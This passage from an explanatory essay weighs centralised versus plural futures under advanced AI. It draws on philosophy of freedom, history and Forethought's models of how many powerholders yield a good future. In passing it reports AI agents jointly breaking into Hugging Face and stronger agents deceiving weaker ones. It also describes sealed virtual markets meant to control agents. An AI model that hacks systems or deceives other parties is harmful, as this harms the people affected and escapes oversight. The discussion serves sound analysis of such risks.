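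Suppose a data centre's noise bothers 100 neighbours, each of whom would pay up to $50 a year for quiet. Quieter fans would cost the company $3,000 a year, less than the $5,000 that quiet is worth to the neighbours. A deal would benefit everyone, but it wouldn't happen if each neighbour had to spend $60 worth of time negotiating. It probably would if an AI delegate could do the negotiating for ten cents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, also predicts that they will dramatically cut the costs of searching, negotiating and making deals.

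The company pays for the fans if the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, but the neighbours have to pay $30 each if the company has a legal right to make noise. Delegates can help people get more from the rights and property they already have, but they cannot bargain well for someone who has nothing the other side wants. They would therefore help people much more under relative disempowerment than under absolute disempowerment.

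AI agents might also increase inequality. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objected that a world with contracts for everything would favour whoever has the better agents, which probably means the rich. A stronger agent might deceive a weaker one, and its owner might bribe whoever enforces the contract. Giving everyone an equally good agent would help, but somebody would have to pay for it. People would also need to know that their agent served them rather than the company that supplied it.

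In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin, Krier and colleagues (2025) propose rules for the markets in which AI agents trade. They argue that general AI might first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, so testing each agent separately would not be enough. They would let agents trade inside virtual economies wholly or partly sealed off from the outside world. Market rules, audits, reputations and oversight would limit the harm that agents could do together.

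A partly sealed market could let agents trade computing time freely but require human approval before they bought land. This would protect the fixed resources, where people's share matters most. However, a post-proliferation world contains many agents that nobody can force into such a market. Exclusion would be a serious penalty only if the approved markets controlled things those agents needed, such as payments, electricity or new chips. If the agents could build a production web of their own, they would have little reason to join.

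### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether groups of five AI agents could share a resource, such as a lake of fish, without ruining it. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake recovers every time, but if each takes 12, it is empty in the third month.

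Most of the models tested emptied the lake or its equivalent, and even the best one kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents cooperated more easily when they could communicate, and they did much better after considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They seemed to fail largely because they didn't foresee the long-term effects of overuse, which suggests that more capable models might do better.

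*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, complicates that hope. In its experiments, AI agents could contribute to a common fund over repeated rounds and pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary language models kept cooperation high. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often did worse because they tended to benefit from the fund without contributing. Better reasoning can help an agent see why a group needs cooperation, but also why it would gain by letting others contribute.

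These results apply only loosely to a real economy. The models were old by late 2026, the groups were small, and the agents could not buy land, lobby a government or make thousands of copies of themselves. The experiments also tested whether AI agents cooperate with one another, not whether they leave anything for people. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, for example, and the trading organisations in Critch's fastest story cooperate while they cover the Earth with factories.

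A more relevant experiment would include a weaker party that owns something the agents want but can no longer offer them useful work. Researchers could let the most successful agents multiply, then compare how much the weaker party keeps with and without property rights, a delegate as capable as the agents, and a tax that some agents can escape.

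## What freedom is worth under constant threat

Many pluralists would accept some danger in exchange for freedom, and Naam says plural societies have done the most to promote it. But people can lack a central ruler without being free. Suppose a woman lives in a small community that no government controls. A man in the next valley owns an AI that could send drones to destroy her home within an hour. He has never threatened her, but she has no way to stop him. Whether she is free depends on what freedom means.

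### Interference, domination and fear

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) distinguishes "negative" freedom, the area in which a person can act without interference from other people, from "positive" freedom, which is being one's own master. The woman has negative freedom as long as the man leaves her alone. If he told her to obey him or lose her home, he would be coercing her, even if he never launched a drone.

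Berlin pointed out that negative freedom, the absence of interference, is compatible with autocracy. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of it, while a democracy might take much of it away. So if that is all freedom is, people could be as free under a tolerant singleton as in a plural world, or freer.

Future interference matters too. If a government forbade 10 of every 100 things the woman wants to do, she could still do 90. Without that government she can do all 100, but suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the man attacks and ends her freedom for good. The number of things she can expect to be able to do then falls below 90 in the sixth year. Berlin quoted the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", and noted that the classical English philosophers wanted laws partly because the strong would otherwise suppress the liberties of the weak.

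The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they have the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. A slave with a kind master is unfree by this definition, even if the master never gives an order. A woman is unfree too if a man could attack her with drones whenever he liked. She would be free of his domination if she had air defences that reliably stopped the drones, or could count on a court to restrain him.

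Republicans in Pettit's tradition separate domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private parties (*dominium*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Having no central ruler removes only *imperium* and may leave people more exposed to *dominium*. But Gädeke (2019) distinguishes domination, which has a structural side, from the opportunistic power one person may happen to have over another. On this view, a passing gunman has power over the woman without necessarily dominating her. The man in the next valley more plausibly dominates her if people like her generally live at the mercy of people like him.

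The political theorist Judith Shklar based her "liberalism of fear" on the worst thing that can happen to people rather than the best. She held that the greatest evil is cruelty, together with the fear it inspires and "the very fear of fear itself" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). Her standard, according to *Judith N. Shklar*, is that adults should be able to make as many decisions about their lives "without fear or favor" as is compatible with everyone else doing the same. If the woman avoids arguing with the man, gives way to him over land and sleeps in a shelter, she is not free in this sense, although nobody has interfered with her.

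| The woman's situation | Free from interference? | Free from domination? | Free from fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, and a neighbour who could attack at will | Yes, until he attacks or threatens to | No | No, if she has reason to expect cruelty |
| No ruler, and defences that she controls and knows to be reliable | Yes | Yes, as far as the neighbour is concerned | Yes, as far as the neighbour is concerned |
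| A despot who leaves people alone | Mostly | No | Only while people can rely on his restraint |
| A government that courts and voters can restrain | Partly, since it enforces laws | Mostly | Mostly |

Reliable defences therefore matter to freedom as well as survival. If Buterin's filters, secure software and personal AIs worked, they would free people from the threat of their neighbours without putting a ruler over them. Without working defences, people in a plural world would be free only in Berlin's negative sense, and might not keep even that freedom for long.

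Shklar wanted power spread among many politically active groups because she distrusted governments, but she still wanted a government, in the form of a constitutional democracy. Walzer's *On Negative Politics* describes the state in this tradition as a "shield and shelter" that protects people even from its own agents.

### When everyone can kill everyone

Pluralists might answer that the woman's problem is inequality, and that an AI as good as the man's would solve it. Philosophers of domination disagree about whether it would. Andreas Schmidt imagines a Wild West town where everyone is an excellent shot, whoever shoots first almost certainly kills, and nobody punishes or avenges a murder. He argues that the inhabitants all dominate one another.

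In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae disagrees. Domination is supposed to involve subordination and an inability to look others in the eye, but nobody in the town is anyone else's inferior. MacRae thinks that if mutual danger counted as domination, the concept would no longer capture what is wrong with having a kindly master or benevolent despot. He claims that accepting Schmidt's view would mean revising the theory much more than people have realised, but not that the view is incoherent.

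The name matters less when judging the town's value. Even if MacRae is right that nobody there has a master, its people still have good reason to be afraid. Equally good weapons may make them equals without making them safe, and better protection from attack would do more for their freedom than more weapons.

A police force might make people safer, but it would also have power over them. *Domination and enforcement* tests the claim that freedom from domination always requires a state. It imagines an ideal society without one, where everyone means well and nobody harms anyone. People there could still harm one another, so by Pettit's definition some domination remains. Some republicans conclude that even this society needs a state. But officials could harm people too, and citizens can control them only as long as the officials go along with it. A state would therefore make people's safety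 depend on officials' willingness to behave well instead of their neighbours'.

*Domination and democratic legislation* similarly concludes that legislative authority, even when democratic, always creates a new site of domination, but that democratic procedures can keep domination to a minimum while giving everyone equal freedom.

The case for a central power must therefore rest on facts about how people behave. *Domination and enforcement* argues that some people will limit others' freedom if left alone, that only a state can adequately prevent this, and that the state can take away less freedom than it protects. If all three claims are true, the freest feasible society has a state. The spread of AI strengthens the first claim, since one malicious person could do more harm. It may weaken the second if cheap defences work without a state. The third depends on how intrusive the state would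 have to be. Bostrom's preventive policing, for example, could take away a great deal of freedom.

### Hobbes's sovereign and Kant's despot

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for a central power in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by scheming in secret or joining with others. They quarrel over gain, safety and reputation. Without a common power to keep them in awe, fear of attack gives each person a reason to strike first. Hobbes counted this condition as war even when nobody is fighting, because the tendency to fight remains. Since nobody can be sure of keeping what they make, there is no industry, trade or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

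Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even a weak person could threaten a strong one. Widely spread AI would make this truer than it was in his time, because a weak person could threaten a whole city. But the same chapter also gives pluralists some support. Hobbes noticed that kings are always ready for war, with forts, guns and spies on their frontiers, yet their subjects can still work and prosper, and he did not conclude that the world needed a single king.

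The fortified communities of a plural world might be like Hobbes's kings. A state could survive a blow that would kill a person, so it had time to respond, and there was less to gain from striking first. If communities with good backups and defences can survive most attacks, their members may live fairly well under constant threat. But if one germ or swarm of drones can destroy a community in a night, the communities are in the same position as Hobbes's individuals, and his argument for a common power applies to them.

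In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wanted a law-governed peace between states but feared a world monarchy. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a ruler who absorbed every state would create a "soulless despotism" that crushed the seeds of goodness and then collapsed into anarchy. He judged even a state of war between separate nations better than such a despotism. He recommended a league of free republics that would renounce war and stay independent. He accepted that reason calls for a world republic, but offered the league as a substitute because states would refuse to give up their independence.

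A distant emperor depended on slow messages and disobedient officials, but AI could read every report, speak every language and enforce the same order in every village. A world government could then keep its laws in force everywhere, so despotism might not end in the collapse that Kant expected. His reason for fearing it would then be stronger, because it could last longer.

His league cannot force a member to keep the peace. Dividing power within a government avoids this problem, but it requires a government. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that people, states, companies and AI systems should check one another's power. They acknowledge that this requires a governance structure that can distribute power, which a patchwork of independent communities would not have.

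### The right to leave

Some pluralists would protect freedom by letting people choose which community to live in. Robert Nozick developed this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence, but everyone in it can leave and imagine another. Nobody can keep people in a world that exploits them, so a world is stable only if none of its members would rather be somewhere else. The nearest real equivalent is a framework in which people found communities, join those that will have them, and leave when they wish. A community may be as strict as its members like, since nobody has to stay.

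Nozick's framework has a central authority. Something must stop communities from conquering their neighbours or holding people captive, and Nozick identified the framework with a minimal state, which does little besides protect people from force, theft and fraud. In the AI debate, this is a mild singleton, so his utopia is a much better argument for variety under a common protector than for a world without one.

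Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a good society as a sea of islands, each with its own authority and none with the right to make the others live by its values. For him, the basic freedom is freedom of association, which includes the freedom to leave. He thinks outsiders should tolerate even communities that give their members very little liberty. He does not require that leaving be easy or that a community prepare its members for life elsewhere.

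Leaving is much harder if every community is a fortress. The woman would have to learn of a better place, get past her own community's guards, survive the journey and persuade someone to admit her. If each step had an independent 60% chance of success, she would have a 13% chance of completing all four.

The other communities would have good reason to turn her away. Suppose a community admits 1,000 newcomers a year, and one in 100,000 would release a germ that killed everyone inside. The community would face a 1% chance of destruction each year, or 63% within a century, even though almost all the newcomers were harmless. Quarantine, searches and separate towns for recent arrivals could reduce the risk. But a careful community will admit fewer people when it is easier to attack from inside.

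Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could leave rulers with little need of their people. If so, threatening to leave would give people less leverage. But such rulers may also have less reason to stop people from leaving, which would help those who had somewhere to go.

Fortress life would tempt people to withdraw into what Berlin called an "inner citadel", teaching themselves not to want what they cannot get. He saw the same attitude in groups that retreat into their own sect or "deliberately insulated territory". Such a retreat may bring security, and people may call it independence, but it doesn't restore any of the options that others have taken away. If people in a fortress said they were content, part of the reason might be that they had stopped thinking about the rest of the world.

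### The worst community

Nobody can stop the worst communities if no community can be overruled. A right to leave does little for children, who cannot use it alone and may never hear of any other way of life. Nozick saw this problem and thought children would have to learn about their alternatives, but someone would have to make reluctant parents allow it. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that where a community gives girls little education and marries them off early, the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Dissidents may know where they want to go but be unable to leave because they are in prison.

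If software can have experiences, digital minds would be in an even worse position. A mind that escaped over a network might leave an identical copy captive with its owner. A small territory with enough computers could also run an enormous number of digital minds. If 999 communities had a million contented people each, and one more ran ten billion digital minds in misery, the miserable would outnumber the contented by ten to one. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but the chance that they are makes it much harder to dismiss the worst community as a regrettable exception.

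Pluralists can reply that a world ruler might be as cruel as the ruler of the worst community. Suppose any ruler has a 10% chance of being cruel. With a single world ruler, there is a 10% chance that everybody suffers, whereas with a thousand independent and equally large communities, about a tenth of humanity almost certainly suffers. The expected number of victims is the same, but in the plural world some victims might escape, and the other communities would show that a better life was possible. Pluralists also expect a world ruler to be worse than average, because the position would attract the most ruthless candidates. This is a good reply for human victims, but it fails if cruel communities create far more digital minds than kind ones do.

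Kukathas replies that a power able to correct every community could also impose its own mistakes on all of them. People disagree about what counts as abuse, and governments that were sure they were rescuing children have taken them from families who had done nothing wrong but belonged to a despised culture. This is a strong reason to limit intervention to clear cases, but it does little to justify ignoring torture, which almost everybody can recognise.

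Pluralists can allow intervention, since neighbours can act without a world government. No higher authority had stopped the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia before Vietnam's army drove them from power in January 1979. By then the regime had killed 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people in under four years. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had attacked across its border. A regime that tormented only its own people might have lasted much longer.

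Such a rescue also requires that an attack can succeed. The defences that would keep a peaceful community safe would protect a cruel one equally well, so if defence has a large advantage, the worst communities might go untouched for ages. If attack has the advantage, rescuers can get in, but so can conquerors. Communities could refuse to sell chips or electricity to a cruel neighbour, or pay it to release its captives, though payment might encourage it to take more. Pluralists should probably hope for a world in which defence has the advantage, even though this objection is strongest there.

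A few common rules could close the gap. Communities might agree to let anyone leave, let outsiders speak to the children, and let inspectors check what runs in large data centres. But if a community refused to comply, the rules would need an enforcer that the community could not resist. Pluralists would then have to accept a weak singleton for this one purpose and try to stop it from taking on others.

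### Somalia and Europe

Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared the government's last years, 1985 to 1990, with 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48.5 years, infant mortality fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and extreme poverty fell from 60% to 43% of the population. But adult literacy fell from 24% to 19%, and school enrolment also dropped. Leeson concluded that having no state can be better than having a predatory one, such as Siad Barre's dictatorship, though he did not claim that it is better than having a good one.

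Critics can fairly object to the comparison. Its starting point is unusually bad because the earlier period includes the dictatorship's war against its own people in the north. The comparison also leaves out the early 1990s, between the two periods, when civil war and famine probably killed a few hundred thousand people. Infant deaths were falling in much of Africa anyway, and Somalis received foreign aid and money from relatives abroad, who lived under working governments. Part of the country was not stateless, because Somaliland, in the north, had built its own government.

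Somalia's later history also bears on the worst-community objection. A famine killed about 260,000 people there between 2010 and 2012, roughly half of them children under five. Drought and high food prices contributed to it, but al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, had also barred many aid agencies from the areas it controlled. No one, including the weak government in the capital, could quickly overrule it.

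Europe is a longer and more hopeful case. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because no one rebuilt the Roman Empire, which at its height had ruled about four in five Europeans. Later rulers had to compete with one another. They needed merchants and lenders, they had to bargain with assemblies and cities, and none could suppress a new idea across the whole continent. Scheidel thinks this lasting fragmentation made modern economic growth and freedom possible.

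People who could cross a border benefited directly. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants left France for the Dutch Republic, England, Prussia and elsewhere, although the king had forbidden them to go. But most French Protestants stayed and at least pretended to convert, even though Europe had many possible refuges.

Competition between European states did great harm. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed an estimated 4.5 to 8 million people, including a large share of Germany's population. Competing empires also shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, so many of the people harmed by Europe's rivalry gained nothing from it. But political unity did not guarantee peace either. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people in China, which a single dynasty had ruled for two centuries.

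Europe's example supports a plural future only if the wars remain survivable. Its rulers fought for centuries without being able to destroy the continent, so competition had time to produce benefits. A similar rivalry fought with engineered germs might end in catastrophe before it produced any. Like the plural societies that Naam praises, the rival states Scheidel describes had laws and courts, so they are weak evidence about a world where any individual can wage war.

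### Whether anyone may impose order

Someone who thinks a central power would be better might still deny that anyone has the right to impose it, just as a doctor may know that an operation would help a patient but have no right to perform it without consent. *Domination and enforcement* separates these questions. Even if the freest feasible society has a state, whether a particular state may force people to obey also depends on how much freedom matters compared with other values and on what follows from one arrangement being better than another.

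The strongest reason for acting without people's consent is that they endanger others. If a laboratory has a 5% chance each year of starting a pandemic, its neighbours may shut it down without its owner's agreement. But self-defence justifies only as much force as the danger requires, so the neighbours may not also govern the owner's schools or religion. A government that stopped dangerous projects abroad, as Herd hopes one will, could appeal to self-defence, but this would not justify its choosing humanity's values for the next million years.

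Kant thought people living without law had a right to force one another into a common legal order. He denied that others could force states into a larger state, because states already have laws of their own. Kukathas could extend this protection to any community that its members accept. The extension is less convincing for a community that keeps its members by force, because it denies them the independence it claims for itself.

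A superintelligent ruler might answer that everyone would consent if they were wiser, and it might be right. Berlin accepted that people may sometimes have to coerce others for a goal such as public health. But he rejected the further claim that the people coerced are really free because their "true" selves have chosen what the ruler forces on them. A ruler who believes this has no reason to notice when people object. Berlin also insisted that people who give up freedom for safety or justice have still lost freedom, even if the exchange was worth making.

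Nozick suggested a condition on imposing order that does not depend on imaginary consent. He argued that a dominant protection agency may forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights by risky methods, but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, most simply by protecting them. For AI, this means that a power that takes away people's means of defending themselves owes them a defence at least as good, including against its own officials. A project that disarmed the world but protected only its own country's citizens would fail this condition, even if it made people much safer on average.

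## Whether more holders of power make for a better future

The number of powerholders, the parties whose values help decide how the future goes, could matter apart from its effects on safety and freedom. Even a power with every right to keep order would have to decide what the future is for, and if it decided alone, the outcome would depend entirely on how good its values were. If thousands of parties decide, some may have much better values than the rest, and bargaining may let those values count.

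Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-run future. Its paper *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is roughly 10,000 to a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

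A powerholder doesn't have to be independent. In a democratic world republic, for example, billions of voters would hold power under a single government. An argument for having more powerholders is therefore an argument against dictatorship, but it supports a plural future only if those powerholders would do better without a common government.

### Four kinds of powerholder

Forethought's main model, which it credits to MacAskill, imagines an auction of the resources of space after AI has made rapid progress. The powerholders are of four kinds:

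- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all, pursue the best values with most of their resources. Forethought assumes they want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings.
- Rivals want the same vast resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers are soon satisfied. They might want a pleasant Milky Way full of people and care little about other galaxies.
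- Destroyers would ruin everything if they could, perhaps by starting a physical process that destroys the universe or a wasteful race to grab space.

Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones between them. If these two groups are equally wealthy on average, the future's value is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals. The value is zero if there are no bodhisattvas or if there is even one destroyer.

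Suppose each of N powerholders has an independent chance p of being a bodhisattva, q of being a rival and d of being a destroyer. The expected value of the future is then

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N].

The term (1 − d)^N is the chance that there are no destroyers. Subtracting (1 − d − p − q)^N removes the cases in which everyone is an easygoer. The difference is the chance that somebody uses the distant galaxies and nobody destroys them. In those cases, bodhisattvas get an average share of p/(p + q).

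This illustrative calculation uses the model but is not one of Forethought's own results. It assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer. With 100 powerholders, the expected value is 0.01, because there is probably no bodhisattva among them. With 10,000 it is 0.43. It peaks at 0.48 with about 26,500 powerholders and falls to 0.18 with a million, because there is then probably at least one destroyer. The table shows what happens if destroyers are rarer or more common.

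| Share of people who are destroyers | Value with 10,000 powerholders | Value with a million | Best number of powerholders | Value at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.50 | No limit | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.43 | 0.50 | 49,500 | 0.50 |
| 1 in a million | 0.43 | 0.18 | 26,500 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.39 | Almost 0 | 15,200 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | Almost 0 | 5,500 | 0.19 |

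The best number of powerholders changes only ninefold when the share of destroyers changes ten-thousandfold, but the loss from exceeding that number changes far more. If destroyers are very rare, a million powerholders do as well as 50,000. If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, a million powerholders almost certainly lose everything.

Forethought estimates that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva, and that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, though it calls the second range a wild guess. Averaging over ranges like these, it finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 if a lone destroyer can ruin everything, and until there are about a million if a lone destroyer can't.

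The paper argues that a lone destroyer would probably fail, because the others would see the danger and demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system. If there were only a 10% chance that a destroyer could succeed at all, the expected value with a million powerholders would be 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 with 26,500. The case for an upper limit on the number of powerholders therefore depends mostly on whether they can defend against destroyers. The model includes no defences, and it counts each destroyer only once, although the risk from many attackers accumulates each year.

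### What the model leaves uncertain

The best number of power holders depends more on the rates of bodhisattvas and rivals than on the rate of destroyers. With one destroyer in a million people, the best number would be about 490 if bodhisattvas and rivals each made up 1% of people, and about 550,000 if each were as rare as destroyers.

However many powerholders there are, the expected value cannot exceed a limit set by the ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals. That limit is 0.5 when the two are equally common and 0.1 when there are nine rivals for every bodhisattva.

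Someone who cares only about reaching a near-best future should prefer fewer powerholders than someone who wants the highest expected value. Expected value peaks at 26,500 powerholders, when there are usually a few bodhisattvas and a few rivals, who split the distant galaxies. At that number, the chance that bodhisattvas get at least 90% of those galaxies is only about 6%. The chance is highest, at about 25%, with some 6,900 powerholders, because there is then a fair chance of having a bodhisattva and no rival.

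Forethought considers the assumption that powerholders' values are independent a major limitation, especially for small groups. People who seize power together would probably be colleagues with similar backgrounds. If 10,000 powerholders were split into 100 equal groups and everyone within a group thought alike, the expected value would be 0.01, the same as for 100 powerholders, instead of 0.43.

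The model also gives no value to a future that contains only easygoers, even if they fill the Milky Way with happy people. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* includes a warning against thinking of futures with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren, since they could still be far better than today's world. Suppose instead that the easygoers' galaxy is worth 0.5 and the distant galaxies are worth the other 0.5. With one destroyer in a million, the expected value is about 0.5 with one powerholder, 0.73 with 21,000 and 0.28 with a million. A million powerholders would then be worse than one, although in the original model they are far better. How much a pleasant but limited future is worth depends partly on whether value has an upper bound.

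Those figures for a single powerholder are too favourable, because they assume a dictator is a randomly chosen person. Forethought points out that many ways of concentrating power select for bad people. Its models also leave out the unfairness of extreme concentration and the illegitimacy of coups. For these reasons, it thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the models suggest.

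### Trade between people with different values

Bodhisattvas can do well in the auction, despite being a tiny minority, because they want things that most people don't. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the general theory, defining moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

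Even opponents can trade. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, and he would have $9,000 left for his campaign.

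Both sides need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat. She could check, or they could each put down a deposit that they would lose if they cheated. She also has to trust that he would not have stopped anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts do little to secure it, because even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done.

A trade can also have effects outside the deal. *Counterfactual Trust* points out that a gift to a compromise charity may free other donors' money for causes the giver dislikes. If Oxfam could use only a limited amount of money, Rebecca and Christopher's $2,000 might lead another donor to give $2,000 to gun control instead, and the deal would leave Rebecca worse off.

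Ord notes that people might start doing harm in order to be paid to stop. Someone indifferent to animals, for example, might start eating meat. He thinks this could not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. But this doesn't follow, because each vegetarian might gain from paying one meat-eater to stop while all the payments together encouraged many more people to demand money. The vegetarians would need to agree among themselves not to pay, which is a coordination problem that moral trade does not solve.

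### When trade is enough

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses whether moral trade could produce a near-best future even if only a minority wanted one. Suppose most people want an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority can have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, so each gets almost everything it wants. Superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

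Trade works well when the parties want different resources, or want things in different places or at different times. It can also work when the same thing can satisfy both sides' values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Trade works badly when several parties have linear values (each always considers twice the resources twice as good) and each wants to use those resources in its own particular way. If two such parties control a galaxy each, the best they can do is agree on a use for both galaxies that each considers almost perfect, and this only doubles what each has. A hundredfold gain would require a use that was nearly ideal for a hundred different values. Similar values may be no easier to reconcile. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less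 to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares about nature.

Much therefore depends on how many people will have linear values. Such values are unusual now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think vast wealth could make them common, because people who have everything they need for themselves will spend the rest of their money on whatever they never get enough of. They guess roughly that if one person in 1,000 is suitably altruistic, such people will make up about one in 100 of those with linear values. This implies that about a tenth of all people would have linear values of some kind.

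That guess gives a discouraging result in the auction model. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and nearly a tenth of all people are rivals, expected value cannot exceed 0.001. It reaches that ceiling with the first few dozen powerholders, so adding thousands more does not increase it. Forethought accepts that the auction model gives little reason for diversity when more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals. The case for having many powerholders then rests on goods that the rivals all value a little.

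### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a society of a million people who own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill their own galaxy with copies of themselves, but also values a galaxy of happy civilisations, wherever it is, a thousandth as much. If everyone acts alone, they all choose copies. But if they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off.

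The happy civilisations are a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody values enough to provide alone. Let m be the value someone places on a unit of resources spent on the shared good, compared with a unit spent on their own favourite project. If N people each contribute a unit, each gains N × m and gives up 1, so the deal is worthwhile once N reaches 1/m. If m is a thousandth, that takes 1,000 people. Forethought's best guess is that m lies between one and a millionth, with each order of magnitude equally likely, so it expects extra powerholders to help until there are about a million.

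However, reaching 1/m only makes a deal possible. In the society of a million, anyone who breaks the agreement keeps a galaxy of copies worth 1 and loses only a thousandth from the shared good, so everyone is tempted to break it. Forethought compares three ways of dividing $100 trillion, in an example where people also need basic goods for themselves and value the shared good at only a five-billionth of their favourite project.

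| Who decides | Basic goods | Favourite projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost all | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spending on the shared good requires both coordination and enough people. Four billion people acting together would still spend nothing on it, because they would number fewer than 1/m.

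Forethought doubts that voluntary agreements can provide the coordination. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% to sign, each person may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. People might also alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers power spread widely among people whom a government can tax. It warns against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute, which is close to the patchwork that many pluralists hope for.

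Funding public goods requires a government that can make everyone pay, but that government might also overrule the few citizens with the best values. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a majority could ban things that only a minority values. In the auction, one bodhisattva among 10,000 people can buy distant galaxies cheaply, but would almost certainly lose a vote on how to use them. A constitution could protect such people by limiting taxes and leaving part of everyone's resources alone, though this would leave less for public goods.

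A dictator can sometimes fund shared goods better than a larger group would. Suppose the world has a million units of resources, and each person keeps one unit for private use and gives the rest to a shared good. A dictator would give 999,999 units, while half a million people with two units each would give only 500,000 if they acted separately. Forethought also considers people who always give a fixed fraction of their wealth, as many seem to do now. In that case, the number of powerholders and their ability to coordinate would not affect the total given.

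Forethought describes how evidential cooperation in large worlds might lead even a selfish dictator to fund shared goods. If the universe contains many beings who reason alike, one being's choice to fund something they all value is evidence that the others are doing so too. A dictator who found this convincing would have a reason to contribute even without partners on Earth, so the argument for many powerholders would be much weaker. But the dictator would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that distant beings make similar decisions.

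What the shared good is also matters, because people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave most of space empty. They might also prefer a deal among fewer people. If a billion members of a nation value its glory 100 times as much as happiness in general, a deal among themselves to promote that glory is worth ten times as much to them as a deal with all ten billion people to promote happiness.

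### Argument among equals

The number of powerholders would matter little if careful thought led everyone to the same values. A dictator could then ask a superintelligent AI for advice, learn what was best and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers believed something like this.

They give several reasons for doubt. People with different values agree about health and wealth today largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, disagreements about ultimate aims will matter more. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now but move far apart as they reflect more.

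Moral truth might not lead people to the same values either. If there is an objective truth about what is best, people may find it so alien that they ignore it once they learn it, or avoid learning it. If there is none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach exactly the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore place more hope in a minority who reach the right values and trade with the rest.

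Sharing power may improve powerholders' thinking even if they don't all converge. Forethought expects a dictator to be surrounded by flatterers who depend on his favour, and perhaps by flattering AIs. People who share power depend less on each other's favour, so they can disagree more freely. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, or from having several groups with different ideologies, and only if they talk to one another and not just to their own followers.

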